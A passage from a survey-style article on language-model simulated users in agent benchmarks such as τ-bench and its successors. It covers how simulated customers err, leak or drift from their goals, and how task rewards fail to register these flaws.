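These figures suggest the default simulated user was already so reliable that a better one could hardly change the scores, but the test covered only conversations in which the agent failed. It therefore missed any in which the user made the agent's job easier by revealing its whole goal in the first message and the agent then succeeded.

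Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, later compared the same strategies on the corrected τ³ tasks, with six open models playing the customer. They had a language-model judge check every conversation for consistency, obedience to the rules, progress through the goal and correct format, rather than look for the cause of failures, and combined the results into a score out of 100. Averaged over the six models, the default user scored 67.3 in the shop and 68.2 at the airline. Verify scored a little over one point higher in both. Reflection, the strategy with the highest success rate in the original test, scored below the default in the shop with all six models. The results call for some caution because the same model served as judge and agent, but there is little sign that either checking or reasoning solves the problem.

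### τ²-bench: a customer who can act

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk, but someone whose phone has lost its signal also has to look at settings, press buttons and report what happens. Barres and colleagues added a telephone-support domain in which the simulated user has 30 tools for inspecting and changing a simulated phone, while the agent has 13 tools for working on the phone company's records.

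τ²-bench models phone technical support as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent and the customer both make decisions and each sees only part of the situation. The agent can switch on roaming for the customer's line, but only the customer can see the phone's screen, and the customer usually doesn't know what to do about what it shows.

In one published task, the simulated user plays John Smith, whose phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. Before the conversation, a program switched the phone to airplane mode and dislodged its SIM card. The simulated user's instructions mention neither fault. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether there are any signal bars, the simulated user calls a tool to check. The tool's output also shows that the SIM card is invalid, but the simulated user reports only what the agent asked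 about. It switches airplane mode off when asked, but there is still no signal. After the agent asks another question, the simulated user checks the SIM card, then takes it out and puts it back in, and service returns.

Under this design, John Smith can't give away the cause of the fault in his opening message because he hasn't looked for it yet, whereas in the shop, the simulated user's prompt contains everything it must hold back. Barres and colleagues also instruct the simulated user to call a tool only when the agent asks and to refuse to do several things at once.

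A program builds the telephone tasks by combining small parts, each with a step that causes a fault, a step that repairs it and a test of the result. This gives 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program checks that the full set of repairs solves each task and that leaving one out doesn't. The grader tests particular conditions, such as whether the phone has service, instead of comparing the entire database with a stored answer, so several solutions can pass even if they leave the database in different states.

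Some customers also have a persona. The "easy" persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and comfortable with ordinary phone functions. The "hard" one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. When the customer had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

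GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74% of shop tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telephone tasks. To measure how much of the difficulty came from dealing with the customer, Barres and colleagues also tested the agent without a customer, giving it a written summary of the problem and control of all the tools, including the phone's. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to work through a customer, and the rate for o4-mini, a reasoning model, was 25 points lower. Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to communication and coordination, but it also includes any failures that the simulated user caused.

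### How often the simulated customer makes mistakes

Barres and colleagues counted the simulated user's errors directly. Two annotators reviewed each conversation, in which GPT-4.1 played both sides. They checked every user turn against the general rules and the customer's instructions, and looked for misused tools and unnatural or inconsistent replies. An error was classed as critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example because the simulated user contradicted its own goal, and as benign otherwise.

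| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Shop | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telephone support | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

The critical error rate for telephone support is 6% in both the paper's table and its text, but zero in the caption to these figures.

These rates are much higher than the one or two out of 50 failures that Yao and colleagues had found. The gap is even wider on the same scale, because the later rates are shares of all conversations rather than of failures. GPT-4.1 failed 26% of shop tasks and 44% of airline tasks. If the annotated conversations failed at those rates, and none had more than one critical error, the simulated user made success impossible in almost half of the failed shop conversations and about 30% of the failed airline ones. These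 shares are rough, because the samples are small and a different model played the customer in the earlier study, but they are large enough that a failure on these tasks can't be assumed to be the agent's fault.

In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the simulated user makes what looks like a harmless error. The instructions for this user, Mei Kovacs, include a user ID but no email address. When the agent asks for her email address, she invents one by adding "@mail.com" to the ID. The search fails, she apologises and gives her name and postcode, and the conversation continues. In τ²-bench, the general rules forbid invented information, and one shop customer's instructions state that he doesn't remember his email address.

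Barres and colleagues credit the lower error rate in telephone support to the tools, which limit what the simulated user can do and give it facts to report. This is plausible, and the difference in total errors between telephone support and the shop is too large to be due to chance. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and the team had not tried giving tools to the shop and airline customers. The difference in critical errors alone, three in 50 against six in 50, is too small to show an improvement.

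### The corrected tasks of τ³-bench

Some failures had a third cause, a wrong stored answer. Princeton HAL, an independent evaluation project, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page. The faults listed on its companion page for the 26 sound tasks include wrong passenger details in the answer, dates already in the past, and answers that required the agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy. An agent that obeyed the policy would have failed such a task. *SABER* (2025), a paper on preventing agents' errors at the steps that change records, also uses a corrected set of tasks and argues that evaluation needs refining to reveal genuine differences.

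Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. According to Sierra's announcement, *τ³-Bench*, many of its corrections to the shop, airline and telephone tasks came from an audit by Amazon, and others came from the benchmark's users, including several from Anthropic. Future AGI, a software vendor, reports a total of more than 75 task fixes in a guide to the benchmark. The fixes removed wrong answers and impossible constraints, clarified ambiguous instructions and added missing fallbacks.

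A missing fallback is a flaw in the simulated user's instructions, though it can look like an error by the user. If the backpack customer's instructions had not covered what to do when grey was sold out, the model playing the customer would have had to guess, and that guess could have determined whether the conversation passed.

The older, faulty tasks are still online with a warning that they are out of date, so a score labeled only "τ-bench" may come from them.

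The 2026 release also added banking tasks, bringing the total to 375 tasks across four domains. A banking agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. Banking customers can use tools too, as customers in telephone support can. The agent may therefore also have to find a tool and give it to the customer, according to the documentation for the version of the benchmark by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

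Another addition replaces typing with live speech. The simulated caller may have an accent, a poor connection and background café noise, and settings control how patient the caller is and how readily they interrupt. *τ-Voice* (2026) describes 278 such tasks and traces 79–90% of failures to the agent.

### Scores in 2026

Developers now publish results on these benchmarks alongside their other capability scores, and agents have improved so much that the best ones score almost the same on telecom support tasks. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects scores, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. A year earlier, GPT-4.1 had scored 34%.

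The newer tasks leave more room for improvement. LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* listed only four models for τ³-bench in June 2026, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 72.9%. At the March release, GPT-5.2 had the best banking score, about 25%, and supplying the exact documents needed raised success only to about 40%. By mid-May, the best score without supplied documents had reached 37.4%, according to Victor Barres's website.

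Scores near 100% in telephone support are hard to reconcile with the 2025 error count. If the simulated user made success impossible in 6% of conversations, no agent could score much above 94%. Either the sample of 50 conversations overstated the rate, or the tasks, the model playing the customer or its prompt changed. Anyone who runs the benchmark can change the customer's model and prompt, and readers can't tell from a single percentage whether they did.

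The model playing the customer varies. In January 2026 entries on Wizwand's *Agentic Tasks on Tau2 Retail*, another collection of scores, GPT-5.1 scores 78.1 on the shop tasks when GPT-4.1 plays the customer and 73.6 when GPT-5.1 does. HyperCLOVA X 32B Think drops by a similar amount, from 71.6 to 67.2. Entries for some other agents, such as GLM-4.5-Air, don't list the customer's model. A gap of four or five points between two agents may therefore be due only to which model played the customer. Sierra provides a viewer for reading the conversations behind the scores on its leaderboard.

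## Where secret goals come from when no database can check them

In τ-bench, the grader can compare a shop's records with a stored answer. Writing help, tutoring and open conversation leave no such records, but the simulated user still needs a secret goal and the grader a standard. Researchers have taken goals for these tasks from existing test questions, logs of real conversations, and tasks they paid people to do.

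### Splitting a complete task into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, start from test questions that a model normally receives in a single message. They cut each question into pieces, called shards, which a simulated user releases over several turns. The question's existing scoring method can also score the conversation.

One of the questions is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other pieces are that the fight is with his sister, how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants, and how fast they melt. The answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12. An assistant that answers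 before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours, and will then have to abandon that answer.

To prepare a question, GPT-4o marks the separate pieces of information and rewords each one so it makes sense alone. The first piece must state the overall request, and the others must work in any order. The team then tests for lost information by giving a model all the pieces in one message, ten times in order and ten times shuffled. A question stays in the set only if both average scores are at least 80% of the score for the original wording. Finally, two team members review and edit the pieces. Preparing a hundred questions takes about three hours of manual work.

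GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It receives every piece and the conversation so far, chooses the piece that fits best (for instance, one that answers the assistant's question), and rephrases it. It may reveal at most one piece per turn, much like an agenda-based user with n capped at one. When Laban and colleagues checked conversations by hand, about 96% of the user's turns revealed exactly one piece. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the pieces run out.

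The team ran 600 questions with 15 models, ten times each. Every model's average score fell when the questions arrived in pieces, by 39% of the single-message score. GPT-4.1's results are typical:

| Task | Original question | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
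| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column controls for the rewording. Across all models, scores with the pieces in one message averaged 95.1% of the original scores, so rewording explains little of the drop. Rewording can matter more when the assistant has to search for documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question changes what a search retrieves even if the meaning stays the same.

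Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good runs on a question (the 90th percentile) with its bad runs (the 10th). Scores on good runs fell by about 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to around 50 points. The assistants often proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on that answer after new information had made it wrong. Having the user repeat all the earlier pieces at every turn recovered only 15–20% of the loss.

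Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on the Python tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the split questions, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 977 of 2,989 model-question pairings (about a third), the model either failed a split question that it had solved when asked it whole or, on tasks with graded scores, lost at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

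Li and colleagues also tested whether the assistant's own earlier replies cause the problem. They replaced each one with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model rewrite its last reply. The average score rose by only 0.027, but the effect was uneven. Replacing a single well-chosen reply improved the outcome in 63.7% of 237 conversations chosen because splitting had clearly hurt the result.

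These experiments test only part of what a secret goal is meant to test. The assistant receives the pieces whether or not it asks for them, so it can have all of them by the last turn without asking a single question. The scores therefore mostly reflect how well it combines information and revises its answer. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) call the experiment a "controlled underspecification stress test" and do not present it as a measurement of natural conversation.

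Splitting a question also requires a known way to score its answer, so the team left out creative writing. Each new piece must affect the whole answer, too. When two models translated a document a couple of sentences at a time, their scores hardly changed, because new sentences did not require them to revise their earlier translations.

### Extracting a goal from a logged conversation

For open conversation, researchers can take goals from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Suh and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B summarise what the user in each conversation was trying to achieve, such as rewriting a text concisely. That summary is the secret goal, written z in the first section.

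Suppose someone pastes a cover letter into a chatbot and asks for a shorter version. They find the result stiff and ask for a friendlier tone. Then they notice that the letter mentions their salary and ask the chatbot to remove that. A summary of the user's goal might be "a short, friendly cover letter that doesn't mention salary." A simulated user can pursue this goal with any assistant, and a judge can check the final letter against it.

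Extraction yields wishes from real people, including some that no benchmark designer would have thought of. But the logs contain no correct answers, so grading depends on a judge's opinion. The logs are also a selective sample. Suh and colleagues extracted their goals from WildChat-1M, which covers conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and people may ask for different things now.

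Filtering narrows the sample further. Gul and colleagues began with about 3.2 million conversations from a later version of WildChat and kept 199,249. The conversations they removed included all those with only one user message. This makes sense for a study of multi-turn conversation, but it leaves out people who got what they wanted immediately and people who gave up after one reply.

### Reconstructing a task that someone has done

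For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected new conversations so that they would know more about the people in them. They paid 107 crowdworkers to work with nine assistants, and collected 450 conversations about maths problems and 459 about writing a document. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average.

Participants chose their own tasks because random assignments had led to shallow conversations. For tutoring, they picked from 1,000 competition-style maths problems. For writing, they chose an email, a blog post or a creative piece, on a suggested topic or one of their own, such as a grandmother's biscuit recipe. Before the writers started working with the assistant, GPT-4o asked them ten questions about what they had in mind, and they had to answer at least six.

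Dou and colleagues then reconstructed each person's side of the task for a simulated user. The basic version gives the simulated user the person's intent and some background, such as the maths problem or who the email is for. A fuller version adds details that GPT-4o extracts from the conversation. For writing, these include preferences about tone, formality and how to sign off. For tutoring, GPT-4o lists the concepts needed to solve the problem and rates the student's grasp of each on a four-level scale, from "knows well" to "not introduced".

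In tutoring, the main secret is what the student doesn't understand. Two simulated students can bring the same problem and need different help. In the human data, there were 34 cases where two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, and in 35.3% of them one person reached the right answer and the other did not. The maths problem alone therefore isn't enough to reconstruct what happened.

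Collecting the conversations this way cost about $10,000, roughly twice what Laban and colleagues spent on more than 200,000 simulated ones. But it gave the researchers the person's own rating of the assistant to compare with the simulated result.

### How much detail to include

A simulated user that receives a full specification may just recite it. Given seven finished requirements, it can pass a completeness check by rewording them one after another, perhaps all in its first message. To avoid this in training, Gul and colleagues gave the simulated user a more abstract version of the intent than the judge had. Dou and colleagues similarly described people by general traits and left out the content of particular messages. They also gave message lengths as loose ranges, so they simulated a person whose messages ran from 3 to 43 words as a user who writes between 1 and 45.

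If a goal has too little detail, the simulated user has to invent the rest. For example, a goal to rewrite a text concisely doesn't include the text. One simulated user might make up a business email and another a school essay, so their assistants would face different tasks. In τ-bench, an invented detail often shows up as a failed search or a wrong record. Without a database, a judge that has only the same short summary may be unable to tell an invented requirement from a real one. Suh and colleagues' role-played users can avoid part of this problem by opening with the real person's first message, but a language model still writes everything after that.

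A reasonable compromise is to give the simulated user the facts and firm requirements but not the wording. A designer can also control when the simulated user receives each detail. Laban and colleagues limit how much it may reveal at a time, but it still has access to the whole question. A stricter design gives the program that writes each message only the new information for that turn, so it has nothing else to reveal.

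### Goals that change by design

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses this stricter design for users who change their minds. The simulated user can reveal a detail (e.g. being vegan), revise one (e.g. moving a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn), or switch tasks (e.g. from finding a restaurant to booking a table).

Every change of goal would normally require a new correct answer. Tack and colleagues avoid this by building each conversation backwards from a test question that has a known answer. By the last turn, the user's request always matches that question. GPT 5.1 invents different values for the question's details, which the user states first and later corrects. It also invents related tasks that might have come before the question. A program then spreads the changes over the conversation. For example, a user can start by asking for New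 York and later change it to Brooklyn, and the result can still be graded against the known answer.

These are GPT 5.5's scores with different kinds of change:

| Changes in the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
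| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

According to The Decoder, Laban suspected that users who change their minds would cause larger losses. The results only partly support this. Revising a detail lowered performance little, and GPT 5.5 did slightly better on software repair with revisions than without. Switching tasks lowered performance much more in maths and database queries. The smaller differences may be noise, since there were only 100 search questions and 50 repair tasks, and in search, combining all three changes lowered performance less than reveals alone.

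Three other models, including GPT 5.1, scored zero on software repair when the conversation contained all six changes. Tack and colleagues found that several agents had used up their tool calls, mostly looking through files. The zeros are therefore poor evidence that the models misunderstood the user.

A different test separates losing track of the goal from failing to act on it. At every turn, Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 a correct statement of everything the user currently wanted. On database queries with task switches, this raised its score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached on the original questions. Losing track of the goal therefore explains much of the drop here, but apparently not all of it.

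The goal changes follow a schedule fixed before the conversation starts, so they don't depend on what the assistant says. This design therefore can't include a customer who reconsiders a backpack after learning during the conversation that grey is sold out. Planned changes also differ from goal drift, in which a simulated user departs from its goal without instructions to do so.

### The problem of hindsight

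An extracted intent describes what a person wanted by the end of a conversation, but the simulated user has it from the beginning. In the cover-letter example, the real person thought about the salary only after seeing it in a draft, whereas the simulated user might ask in its first message to leave the salary out.

Writing a simulated user's goal in hindsight matters most for assistants that help people work out what they want. Offering two contrasting drafts can help a person who is undecided about tone, but a simulated user with a settled preference gains little from the comparison. Training or scoring with such users may therefore undervalue offering contrasting drafts. Hindsight does little harm when the request was clear from the start, such as fixing the spelling in a paragraph.

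The goal can also include the original assistant's suggestions. Suppose the assistant in the log suggested ending the letter with a quotation, and the person agreed. The summary may then list a quotation among the user's wishes, and a judge could mark down a new assistant for leaving it out, even though the person hadn't thought of it themselves.

It is hard to tell from logs how often real users start a conversation without a complete goal. Suh and colleagues describe real intents as typically underspecified at first, and Dou and colleagues hold that many instructions emerge during the conversation. The finding that first messages convey 56% of a user's eventual aims fits this view, but people also leave out things they already know. Laban and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which people given complete instructions to convey through a chat conveyed everything only 34%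 of the time. When an aim first appears in the third message, the user may have just thought of it or may have had it in mind earlier without mentioning it.

Tack and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem, because the program writing the first message doesn't have the final goal. But a language model invented the earlier wishes, so the changes of mind may not resemble those of real people.

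The questions Dou and colleagues asked before each writing task come closer to a solution, because the answers record what people wanted before the assistant could influence them. Answering at least six questions probably made these writers better prepared than most people who open a chatbot. Still, comparing their answers with the preferences GPT-4o extracted afterwards would roughly measure how much of an extracted goal formed during the conversation.

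## Simulated users that reveal the goal too early

A simulated user that is given its whole goal at the start can reveal all of it in its first message. Agenda-based simulators limited how much the user revealed per turn, but a prompt can only instruct a language model to hold back. Premature disclosure occurs when the model violates that instruction and gives information before the assistant has asked for it.

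### Why a language model gives its goal away

Developers train general-purpose language models to be helpful assistants that answer completely and anticipate the next question. When a model plays a customer, the same habits lead it to put the request, the conditions and the account details all in the opening message. The prompt makes this worse because the model sees everything the customer should hold back each time it writes a message.

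Experiments with simulated callers fit this explanation. In *SpokenUS*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) gave five speech models goals from recorded conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains. The models tended to mention the details of their goals within the first few turns, whereas the people in the recordings spread them out. The team then told one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, to convey at most one or two details per turn, but the timing hardly changed.

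Lee and colleagues suspect that such models struggle to play someone who needs help because they were trained as assistants. Another speech model, PersonaPlex, was told to play a woman looking for a hotel but opened by asking how it could help with the hotel booking. The team also trained its own model on task-oriented dialogues to play the caller. By the third turn, it had mentioned 49% of its details, compared with 70% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which is about the same size. Part of that difference arises because the training dialogues deliberately split long items such as phone numbers over several turns. A three-billion-parameter model is also a weak test of whether instructions work, since larger models may follow them better.

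### Forms of premature disclosure

Jain and Sandhu distinguish three forms of early disclosure in UserProxyBench, and each removes something different from the test. In one, the simulated user volunteers facts the agent hasn't asked for, like a customer who starts a phone call by giving his name and number. This usually saves the agent a question or two.

The simulated user may also recite its whole specification. The backpack customer would then begin by asking to exchange the blue backpack for a grey one if grey is in stock, and otherwise to leave the order as it is. The customer would also say that they have lost the order number and give their email address instead. The agent would no longer have to ask about the colour, find another way to identify the order, or check what to do if grey is sold out.

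The simulated user may also diagnose the problem before the agent can. Suppose a customer whose phone has no signal checks the SIM card without being asked and reports that it has come loose. The agent was supposed to work out what to check, so the customer has done the agent's reasoning as well as providing the answer.

### Leaked titles in film recommendation

The problem appeared early in research on conversational recommenders, which are programs that suggest films or products during a chat. In a test called iEvaLM, a language model plays someone whose secret goal is a particular film, and the recommender succeeds if that film is among its top suggestions. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, found that the simulated user sometimes named the film. The goal also leaked in a second way, because each test continued a conversation that people had started, and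 the title had already come up in some of these conversations.

Zhu and colleagues recalculated the results without the successes that involved a leak. On ReDial, a collection of film conversations, ChatGPT's first suggestion was right in 22.0% of cases, which fell to 14.9% without the simulated user's leaks and to 4.4% without either kind of leak. With ten suggestions allowed, the recommender KBRD found the film more often than another recommender, BARCOR (22.9% against 19.0%), but less often once both kinds of leak were excluded (14.3% against 18.7%). These corrections probably go too far, since a recommender might have found some of the leaked films anyway.

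To prevent these leaks, Zhu and colleagues built a simulated user that knew only the film's attributes, such as its genre or director, until the recommender had found the film. They also used separate prompts for small talk, answering questions and responding to suggestions. On ReDial, with 50 suggestions allowed, excluding leaks lowered the four recommenders' scores by 7–18% with the earlier simulated user and by at most 0.3% with the new one.

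Hiding the title did not stop every leak. A simulated user talking about a favourite director could list that director's best-known films from general knowledge, and the secret film might be among them. On the other collection of conversations, excluding such leaks still reduced ChatGPT's first-suggestion score by 8.9%. A shop customer's order number is safer, because a model that hasn't seen it can't work it out.

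Later research on recommendation has looked at realism more broadly. For example, *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Tennenholtz and Jeong, 2026) collected conversations between people and AI shopping assistants and used them to build and check simulated shoppers. Prompted simulators still have a related weakness. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that they accept most film suggestions whatever their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half, so a recommender doesn't need to discover what the simulated user prefers.

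### How UserProxyBench scores the simulated user

Zhu and colleagues could find leaks by looking for a title. But a customer-service goal has many parts, and whether the simulated user reveals one too early depends on what the agent has asked so far. Jain and Sandhu therefore wrote separate criteria for each of 375 tasks from τ-bench's successors: 114 in telephone support, 114 in retail, 97 in banking and 50 in airline service.

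Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the criteria from the customer's private instructions, the general rules, the customer's tools and one sample conversation. Each criterion had to quote the passage it was based on and concern only the customer's behaviour. GPT-5.6-Sol then reviewed the drafts. The final 2,141 criteria, between five and six per task on average, cover premature disclosure, unsupported claims, departures from the goal, and failures to give information or act when asked.

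Seven models then played the customer in every task, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer. For conversation i, the fidelity fᵢ is 1 if the simulated user passed every criterion that applied and 0 if it failed any. The User Fidelity Score is the average over N conversations:

UFS = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

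This standard is strict, since a simulated user that passed each of six criteria 97% of the time, independently, would score only about 0.83. Giving a phone number one turn early also lowers the score as much as abandoning the goal, so the score is most useful with a breakdown of the failures.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's mean reward | Mean fidelity | Agent's reward, telephone support | Fidelity, telephone support |
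|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | .864 | .965 | .711 |
| Gemma 31B | .737 | .845 | .912 | .781 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .778 | .947 | .474 |
| Gemma 26B | .720 | .759 | .833 | .588 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .720 | .752 | .947 | .737 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | .779 | .612 | .895 | .254 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .644 | .599 | .895 | .325 |

The same agent's mean reward varied by 15.2 points depending only on which model simulated the customer. About half of that spread comes from GPT-5.4-mini, since the other six models are within 7.6 points of each other. Choosing a simulated user by the agent's reward would be a mistake, because the agent earned a higher reward with Qwen3.6 35B than with Gemma 31B, even though Qwen broke its instructions far more often.

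In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had failed at least one criterion. Telephone support was worst: about 45% of all its conversations contained a violation, and nearly nine in ten of those still earned the reward. Yet annotators who read conversations for Barres and colleagues found the fewest errors in telephone support. The studies used different models to simulate customers, but the annotators may also have accepted an unprompted name and number as ordinary behaviour, which a written criterion about disclosure would count as a failure.

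### What the task reward misses

Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's success rate in conversations with and without each kind of failure, keeping the domain and the model that played the customer the same. Departures from the goal were fairly rare (134 failures) but lowered the success rate by 0.52 on average. Premature disclosure was the most common failure (480) but lowered it by only 0.04. The direction of this effect was also inconsistent, and in the median comparison the agent did slightly better when the customer disclosed information too early.

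The difference arises because the reward depends on the final state of the database. That state is wrong if the customer asks for the wrong item, but it can still be correct if the customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it.

In telephone support, for example, the agent succeeded in 108 of 114 tasks, a reward of .947, whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer. But Sonnet failed at least one of the criteria for following its instructions in 60 conversations, and GPT-4.1-mini did in 30. Even if these included all six of the agent's failures, the customer broke its instructions in at least 54 of the agent's successes with Sonnet and at least 24 with GPT-4.1-mini. Not all of these violations were disclosures, but the reward doesn't reflect any of them.

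Sonnet is more capable than GPT-4.1-mini and costs about 29 times as much per conversation, but it was no more reticent when simulating the telephone customer. It was, however, more faithful than GPT-4.1-mini in the shop and in banking. Holding back information also seems largely separate from following the other instructions. Across the seven models, fidelity on the disclosure criteria was almost uncorrelated with fidelity on the other criteria, and leaving out the disclosure criteria moved Qwen3.6 35B from sixth place to third.

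Premature disclosure left the agent with less to do. Among successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average when the customer disclosed too much. The direction was the same for all seven customers. A reward of 1 is therefore not enough to show whether the agent gathered the information it needed or the customer volunteered it.

In reinforcement learning, this could keep an agent from learning to ask for information. Suppose the customer gives a phone number in the opening message of all eight attempts at a task. The rewards then don't depend on whether the agent would have asked for the number, so training can't reinforce asking. If the designer also penalises long conversations, asking the customer to confirm something they have already said will lower the agent's reward. Jain and Sandhu did not train an agent, so how much this harms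 one remains untested.

Each customer model also played each task only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied the criteria, so any misreading of the instructions could affect both steps. One of the researchers checked ten tasks in full and 50 further criteria or judgments, but the check was not blinded and no second person repeated it. The comparison of success rates is observational, so if simulated users tend to say too much on harder tasks, for instance, the difficulty of those tasks could hide a benefit to the agent.

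The tiny effect on reward may also be specific to GPT-5.5, a strong agent that would usually have asked the right questions. A weaker agent could gain more from a customer that volunteers details. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-mini read transcripts of complete conversations and listed what the caller wanted. It scored 86.8 out of 100 with the caller that gave its details early and 73.8 with the one that spread them out. Pace explains only part of this gap, because the second caller also corrected itself and split up long numbers. However, every caller in this comparison had conveyed its full goal by the end.

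### Holding information back by design

*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) tries to make the disclosure rule more precise by sorting the task specification into levels of sensitivity for its simulated users, including a τ²-bench version. Each level has a penalty, which the simulated user is told to weigh when deciding what to reveal. The full specification is still in the prompt, however, so the model can fail to follow this instruction.

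Another approach ties each fact to a question. In the benchmark VagueBench, from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a strong language model judges whether the assistant's question matches a hidden detail. If it does, the simulated user reveals only that detail. For example, a question about roughly how much the user wants to spend matches the budget, even without the word "budget". *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations with laypeople, tests whether such limits hold. For 72 cases, legal experts agreed in advance on what each answer could disclose, then checked for hidden facts beyond that. Merely mentioning a legal topic rarely led the simulated client to reveal such facts.

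A simulated user that waits to be asked before revealing something can still be unrealistic. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, study assistants that people talk to about personal troubles. If the simulated user answers everything, an assistant can score well by asking many questions without earning the user's trust. Their simulated user therefore keeps what it might say, from plain facts to deep vulnerabilities, behind five gates. An assistant opens the middle gate by accurately reflecting a feeling, and loses progress by judging or lecturing.

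A program kept track of the gates while the team generated training conversations, and the simulator learned the behaviour from those conversations. The simulator still has the whole inventory in its prompt, so it follows the gates only because it was trained to. Leaving the gate information out of the training examples changed the ranking of 12 companion assistants more than repeating the test with a new random seed did. When the team instead prompted GPT-5.1 to play the user, the ranking barely changed, but all the scores went up.

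Tack and colleagues' stricter design keeps later information away from the program that writes the simulated user's messages. This is harder to use when the agent can ask about anything at any time, because something has to recognise the question and fetch the right fact. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) tracks progress through the goal, which mainly helps the simulator remember what is left to say rather than choose when to say it.

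### People who open with everything

Many real callers begin with a name and a phone number, though a simulated customer who does so breaks the benchmark's rules. Some people also state their whole goal at the start, but this is less common. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, used keyword rules to find nine kinds of request information, such as a budget, a location or a correction, in people's messages to chatbots. He examined conversations with at least five user messages in which the rules had found something. In 15.7% of those from a commercial collection and 12.2% of those from a public one, the first message already contained every kind the rules found in the conversation.

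These figures probably understate how often people give their whole request in the first message, because someone who does may get an answer immediately and never send five messages. However, the keyword rules miss a lot, and they count a first message that mentions a budget as complete on that point even if the person changes the amount later.

Early disclosure is therefore a fault in a simulated population more than in any one conversation, and tests by Zhou and colleagues support this view. They replayed real work sessions with simulated users and made a second version of each in which the user moved later requirements into the opening messages. They scored both versions with four sets of measures. Even the best measure in each set scored the normal version higher in only 53–58% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Comparing whole samples worked much better. When samples were scored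 on the mix of actions that users took, a normal sample outscored an entirely front-loaded one with a probability of 0.96. The probability was 0.56 when only a tenth of the conversations were front-loaded.

Zhou and colleagues also propose measuring how much of the information in a conversation comes from the user. A language-model judge lists the key points and attributes each to the user or the agent. If u is the user's share, the measure compares the odds for simulated and real users:

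OR = [u_sim / (1 − u_sim)] / [u_real / (1 − u_real)]

The score is 100 times the smaller of the odds ratio (OR) and 1/OR. Suppose real users supply 60% of the points and simulated users supply 80%. The odds are 1.5 and 4, so OR is about 2.67 and the score is 37.5. A simulated user that supplied only 36% would get the same score for saying too little. But the measure ignores when each point was supplied, so a simulated user that says everything in the first message can score as well as one that says the same things over ten turns.

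## Simulated users that lose or change their goal

Goal drift occurs when a simulated user omits, contradicts, replaces or abandons part of its goal without being instructed to. It differs from early disclosure, in which the user reveals its goal too soon but still pursues it. In UserProxyBench, goal drift was rarer than early disclosure but made the agent fail far more tasks.

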